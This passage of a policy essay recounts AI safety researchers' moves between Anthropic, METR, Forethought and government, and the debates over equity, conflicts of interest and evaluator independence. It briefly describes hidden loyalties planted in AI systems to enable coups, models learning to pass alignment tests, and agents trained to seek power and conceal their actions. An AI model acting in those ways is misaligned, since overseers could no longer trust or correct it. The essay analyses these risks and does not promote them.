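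The second caution is serious. If the danger is close to as great as he believes, the moments that matter most will probably be those that require Anthropic to give up a lot. He thinks there may come a point when Anthropic should drop out of the race, even if no other lab does, and turn to advocacy or to publishing alignment research. He wished he were more confident that it would. Just over three months after he joined, version 3 of the RSP removed one of the few written commitments that might have required something similar.

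Carlsmith's argument rests only partly on Anthropic being good for the world. He knows people whose safety work he admires at institutions he thinks are much more likely to be harmful. His rule of thumb is that employees strengthen whatever their institution is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful one will usually do harm, though a particular job can be an exception. Allowing exceptions makes his position harder to refute, but it also means that each person has to judge their own case, and people tend to do so generously.

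Carlsmith's support for "capability restraint", which means slowing or halting the development of advanced AI, is in tension with his new job at Anthropic. He wants the world to coordinate so that no one builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. Some people who agree with him think they should work on this from outside the companies, which have strong incentives to resist restraint. Carlsmith answers that any pause would need to buy time for safety research, so somebody has to do that research. He also thinks companies can promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation.

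One LessWrong reader asked why, given all this, Carlsmith had not signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence would be safe, and strong public support for it. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed. Carlsmith replied that he supported the right kind of global prohibition, but had got stuck on how much public support a technology should need once it was safe. He said he might still sign.

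Carlsmith has less of an answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety. Putting so many in one company could encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise it and leave other groups short of staff. In a separate argument about hiring on LessWrong, one participant listed from memory 30 people at Anthropic, including Olsson, who had already worked on technical safety elsewhere, and said there were probably about as many again. Carlsmith thinks the concern is real but accepts that he is adding to the problem, because he could not do this particular work as well anywhere else.

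### Legitimacy, free speech and equity

When well-known safety researchers join an AI company, outsiders may trust the company more than they should. Carlsmith accepts that his move sends a signal, which is partly accurate because he would be less comfortable working for some of Anthropic's competitors. He published his reasons so that people could see the limits of his endorsement. He was more worried about misalignment than he thought the typical Anthropic employee was, thought he might have pushed harder for regulation, and did not feel obliged to defend the company.

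That works for people who read the post, but many more will only hear that a prominent critic of the AI race now works at Anthropic. Another LessWrong commenter said that many Anthropic employees seemed to share Carlsmith's fears, but that these fears did not appear to guide the company's lobbying. If so, Anthropic gets credit for employing worried people without having to adopt their views in Washington.

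Working for a company can also make people less willing to criticise it. Carlsmith settled the terms for his own writing before he started. He needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there. On other subjects, including AI, he can write what he likes as long as he makes clear he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informed. He acknowledged that confidential information, social pressure and lack of time could still limit him, and said he would regard losing the ability to write as a strong reason to leave.

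The evidence is mixed on how freely Anthropic staff can speak about the company. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes a few months as a junior employee in 2022 and 2023. He chose which memories to share partly by whether they went against the spirit of the confidentiality agreements he had signed, so those agreements still affected what the public could learn more than three years later. Carlsmith, however, was able to announce his new job in a post saying that his employer might help to end the human race, which he showed to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing.

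In the sharpest exchange on LessWrong, a reader asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting equity in Anthropic. The reader thought that someone who evaluates Claude's constitution might conclude that further training or release was unsafe, and that, as a basic precaution, such a person should not stand to lose a fortune by saying so.

An Anthropic employee who held equity answered first. He doubted that the equity affected him much, since he never noticed himself thinking about it when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money. He thought many other things biased him, including his colleagues, his secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of having inside knowledge. Another reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it.

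Other participants disagreed about whether giving up equity would make a safety researcher more persuasive. Outsiders often assume that warnings of extinction are good for business, so they might find a researcher with no shares easier to believe. Inside the company, keeping equity could help, because an employee who asks colleagues to accept a loss has a stronger case if he will lose money too.

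Carlsmith conceded that the conflict of interest was real. He said it was worst for the company's leaders, who have the most shares and influence, and for the biggest decisions, such as leaving the race. But he would not turn down that much money casually. He could give some of it away, and he also wanted security, freedom to choose his later work and the means to help his family. He decided to accept the equity for now, but said he might give it up if his role or the situation changed.

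This answer is honest, but it doesn't resolve the problem. The employee may well be right that colleagues influence everyday work more than shares do. But the reader was asking about something rarer, a decision that could wipe out much of the company's value, and people can't learn much about that from ordinary disagreements. Version 3 makes the question more pressing because it replaced a rule with the judgement of people, most of whom own shares. Donation pledges reduce the personal stake. A recruiter told Vendrov that all the co-founders had pledged to give away equity, and invited him to pledge two-thirds of his own. But a donor who plans to do good with the money still has a reason to want the shares to go up.

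### The calls to leave in 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026. He said neither company was acting responsibly and both were gambling with people's lives. According to Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, he left two months before his equity vested, so he gave up the financial stake that created a conflict of interest.

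The best-known reply came from Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger said Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A year earlier, Carlsmith had named Hubinger as one of the people whose work at Anthropic seemed clearly right to him. Coxon and Hubinger largely agree about the danger but disagree about what an employee should do about it.

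Joe Benton, who had worked under Hubinger, left Anthropic in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified of what they were building. They felt trapped, because less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped, and they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. Benton thought that political support for slowing down was unlikely while only the companies could see what was happening at the frontier, and he hoped to change that from outside.

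A month after Coxon resigned, Yoshua Bengio made the general case for leaving in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Bengio's research helped create modern AI, and he addressed the piece to the researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had spent years playing down the danger because he loved his research, and he suspected that others were now doing the same. He rejected the claim that America must get ahead of China, and each company's belief that only it could be trusted to be first.

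Bengio allowed that there were "real reasons to continue" working at the companies, above all that employees have much more information and far greater resources than the public. But he complained that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and sometimes gave way to the goal of releasing the next model. He also offered an alternative in LawZero, a nonprofit he runs that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He said that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. LawZero needs staff, so Bengio was recruiting as well as arguing, but the offer weakens the idea that serious technical safety work requires a job at a frontier company.

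Anthropic's chief executive gave his own answer the next month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei recalls asking himself early in his career whether he should work on AI at all. He decided that the size of the risk depended on choices made by the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He argues that because many developers can build powerful systems, it matters enormously how carefully each one trains and tests its models, and whether it is willing to hold a model back.

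Carlsmith would agree with much of that, but it is unclear whether concerned employees can get the company to choose caution when doing so requires sacrifice. Zarkesh (2026) is pessimistic in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team and quit in the summer of 2026. He still thinks that Anthropic hires altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, but he sees this as part of the problem, because people who believe their company is the best one can justify almost anything that keeps it ahead. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually, he says, it came to see pushing it forward as desirable.

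Zarkesh's account is one former employee's view, and Anthropic's record is more mixed than he suggests. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with bold stands, some of which required substantial sacrifice, and judges its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. Zarkesh's argument is still relevant to the premise Carlsmith's case most depends on, that Anthropic is better than its rivals. Carlsmith joined partly because he believed this, and Zarkesh saw the same belief become a reason not to slow down.

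## Research groups, evaluators and government, 2024 to 2026

Carlsmith went on to an AI company, but Davidson joined Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Cotra joined METR, which now has staff working inside Anthropic's offices. Christiano, the former adviser, joined the US government and later the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

### Davidson at Forethought

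Davidson's earlier model covered the years in which AI gradually takes over human work. At Forethought he has concentrated on what happens once AI can do all the research needed to improve AI. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), he and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that such systems would produce more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would produce more than ten.

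The estimate assumes that AI has fully replaced human researchers and that the supply of computing power stays fixed, so every gain comes from better software. The answer then depends on three things that nobody can measure well:

- how much faster research goes when the AI researchers first take over
- how quickly new ideas get harder to find
- how far software can improve before it reaches a limit

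The second matters most for whether progress keeps speeding up. If doubling the total research effort more than doubles software efficiency, each round of progress makes the next one faster. If efficiency less than doubles, the acceleration fades. Davidson and Houlden present their percentages as guesses.

A common objection is that a huge number of AI researchers might achieve little if they all had to wait for the same chips to run their experiments. Davidson agrees that waiting for chips would slow research down, but he thinks better researchers could learn more from each experiment and find experiments that need less computing power.

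His other main subject is the seizure of power. In April 2025, Forethought published a study of AI-enabled coups that he wrote with Finnveden and Hadshar. People who take over a country have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse to carry out orders. He and his co-authors argued that AI could remove that check in several ways. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him, someone could hide a secret loyalty in systems that an army or government later uses, or a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself. They recommended rules that forbid models to help with coups, outside checks for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions.

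The two subjects are connected because, if AI can compress years of progress into months, one company could pull far ahead of everyone else before a government noticed. A well-meaning company would pose this danger too, because a few of its people would still hold the power.

### Cotra at METR

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded. It became a separate nonprofit in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. Three months earlier, it had helped to develop responsible scaling policies by publishing a description of them. It now monitors companies' revisions to such policies.

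Cotra led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety programme in 2024 and worked on the strategy for its AI giving in 2025. According to her METR staff profile, she now works on threat modelling (working out how an AI system could cause harm) and assesses the risk of losing control of advanced AI. She previously funded other people's research on this risk.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) gave her own view, not METR's, of what outside evaluators should do. She thought it was premature for them to verify companies' safety claims or audit their compliance, as many people wanted, because the claims were too vague to check. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model that scores well on an alignment test may just have learned to pass it.

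She argued that evaluators should work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed than company staff do, could join the argument over standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. She admitted that staff time and trade secrets limit what evaluators can publish. METR had just investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and its report described the methods but left out the prompts and the code.

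### How independent METR is

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He named METR as an example, compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and said Anthropic would start at once. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the METR team had begun work. Six METR employees received desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

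The day after Amodei's proposal drew wide attention in Washington, critics were asking who METR's people were. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it was not, because METR was too close to Anthropic and too small, and Anthropic could take away any authority it had.

His evidence on social ties is solid, because some of it is METR's own admission that some staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares an office building with some of them. He argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) added that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Christiano, who had since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. METR's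 report came out on 26 August and Christiano announced his new post two weeks later, on 9 September. The reply leaves open when he and OpenAI started talking about it.

Joe Benton's move from Anthropic to METR attracted the same criticism. People in the industry told Curi that the field has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to testing models. Both points are true, but they explain the conflicts without removing them.

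Gyges also wrote that several prominent METR employees had held prominent roles at Coefficient Giving, but did not name them. METR's website confirms this for Cotra. Her history matters less than Benton's for a judgement of Anthropic, because she worked for a funder and not for Anthropic.

The complaint about money concerns METR's use of a large number of free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier companies, or donations made at their direction, but Gyges points out that tokens are worth cash. The tokens also matter under Anthropic's own standard, which is that an evaluator should hold no equity in a company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations,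 so losing them would hurt its work.

Anthropic's arrangement with another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is weaker on this point. Anthropic pays Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

METR has an indirect link to Open Philanthropy, which recommended about $1.5 million to ARC in 2022, when the future METR was still part of ARC. Gyges says METR has mostly cut that tie, but that its recent funding included $10 million from a programme at RAND, a policy research organisation, which Coefficient Giving had funded. He suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but concedes he can't prove it. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so if the RAND money was part of that,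 it made up about a seventh. METR's list of donors includes the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, but neither Coefficient Giving nor RAND. The list is incomplete, so their absence doesn't show that Gyges is wrong.

The most serious accusation concerns the stake in Anthropic owned by Coefficient Giving's largest donors. In a post on X calling for a congressional investigation, Kevin Bass (2026) alleged that Good Ventures held Anthropic stock worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about sixteen months later, and that this stock made up most of the foundation's portfolio. He concluded that METR was on "Anthropic's payroll". The figures come from what Bass calls his own audit. American foundations list their investments in annual tax returns, which appear long after the year they cover, so the mid-2026 value can't have come from a tax return.

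Even if the figures are right, the conclusion doesn't follow. Gains on Anthropic shares would have to pass through Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving and RAND before reaching METR, which has plenty of other donors. A broader version of the worry is harder to dismiss. If Good Ventures does hold a stake of that size, much of the money for AI safety work depends on Anthropic doing well, and people at METR may later want jobs or grants from that field. Unlike old friendships, this dependence can be reduced, because donors can sell the shares.

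Gyges had read that METR employed about 35 people, against thousands at Anthropic, and doubted that more than a few of the 35 worked on evaluations. Six METR employees then moved into Anthropic's offices, but six people can't watch everything a company of that size does.

His point about authority is his best, though he ranks it last. A bank can't ask its supervisor to leave, but METR knows that Anthropic can end its access at any time. METR used to be blunt about its lack of authority. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a statement about its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, called those projects informal pilots or research collaborations and denied that they amounted to oversight. The new access goes much further, but the law still gives METR no power over Anthropic.

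### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR's record is the best evidence on whether these ties have made it lenient. In a May 2026 review, METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that its models posed little risk through automated research (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

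Anthropic published another risk report in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Both this review and the earlier one suggest that METR was not just trying to please Anthropic.

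On the same day, METR published its first large study based on the new access. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, an early part of the process Davidson had modelled. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. That is some evidence against the objection about chips, but human researchers were still doing part of the work, and Davidson's estimate starts from the point when AI does all of it.

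Most readers learned of the result from headlines. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before. The figure was hard to check because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the material could "accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions, to reveal that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and to say whether a finding depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

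Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, had told French readers in October that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions. That was correct, but readers who can't see the evidence for a conclusion have to trust the evaluator. Cotra had argued six weeks earlier that they should not have to, at least on hard scientific questions. The redactions matter more here than they would in a routine safety test, because METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's reason for them isn't a bad one, since publishing how to speed up AI research could make the race worse. But the company still decides which evidence is too dangerous or too valuable to show.

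In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) raised another conflict of interest. METR's disclosures showed that one of its evaluators had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. On the checklist it used, which comes from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, METR had to say only whether anyone worked for the company at the same time, so it could truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman compared this with scientific journals, some of which ask authors about the previous four years. He also complained that the forum's rules can't deal with an evaluator's fear of losing future access, and that they allow donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

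METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest, and Bak-Coleman could make this criticism only because METR had disclosed the job talks. But METR could have avoided this conflict by taking the person off the assessment. Someone negotiating for a job has a direct reason to please the employer, so this is a more ordinary and more convincing problem than the chain of donors.

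### Christiano and the people in government

Christiano moved from ARC into government in April 2024, when the US Commerce Department named him head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that could threaten national security.

Christiano serves on the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the chance of catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and explained that he used the numbers to convey his beliefs and did not derive them from a model.

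Part of his reasoning resembles Davidson's. He wrote that once AI can do all AI research, six months might bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made since 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He thought full automation could be several months or several years away. He was also alarmed that companies train AI agents by rewarding them for results. An agent trained this way might learn to seek power and hide what it has done whenever that earns more reward, and he thought recent incidents showed that this was no longer just theoretical.

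Christiano did not think OpenAI or the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", by slowing down when necessary, sharing evidence and working towards common standards. He said that by joining he neither endorsed nor criticised the company's safety practices, and he asked outsiders to judge every developer by behaviour they could verify. Carlsmith had similarly tried to limit his endorsement of Anthropic. Christiano has the advantage of a formal oversight role, though Toner also had one when the board tried to remove Altman.

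Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows with technical knowledge in federal agencies and congressional offices. Critics of Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington often mention these fellows alongside its former staff, but most fellows have never worked for Open Philanthropy, and they answer to the offices that host them. The fellowships raise the separate question of whether a private donor should pay for people who advise the government. Toner and Beckstead, whose policy work is the best documented among the alumni, try to influence legislators from outside government.
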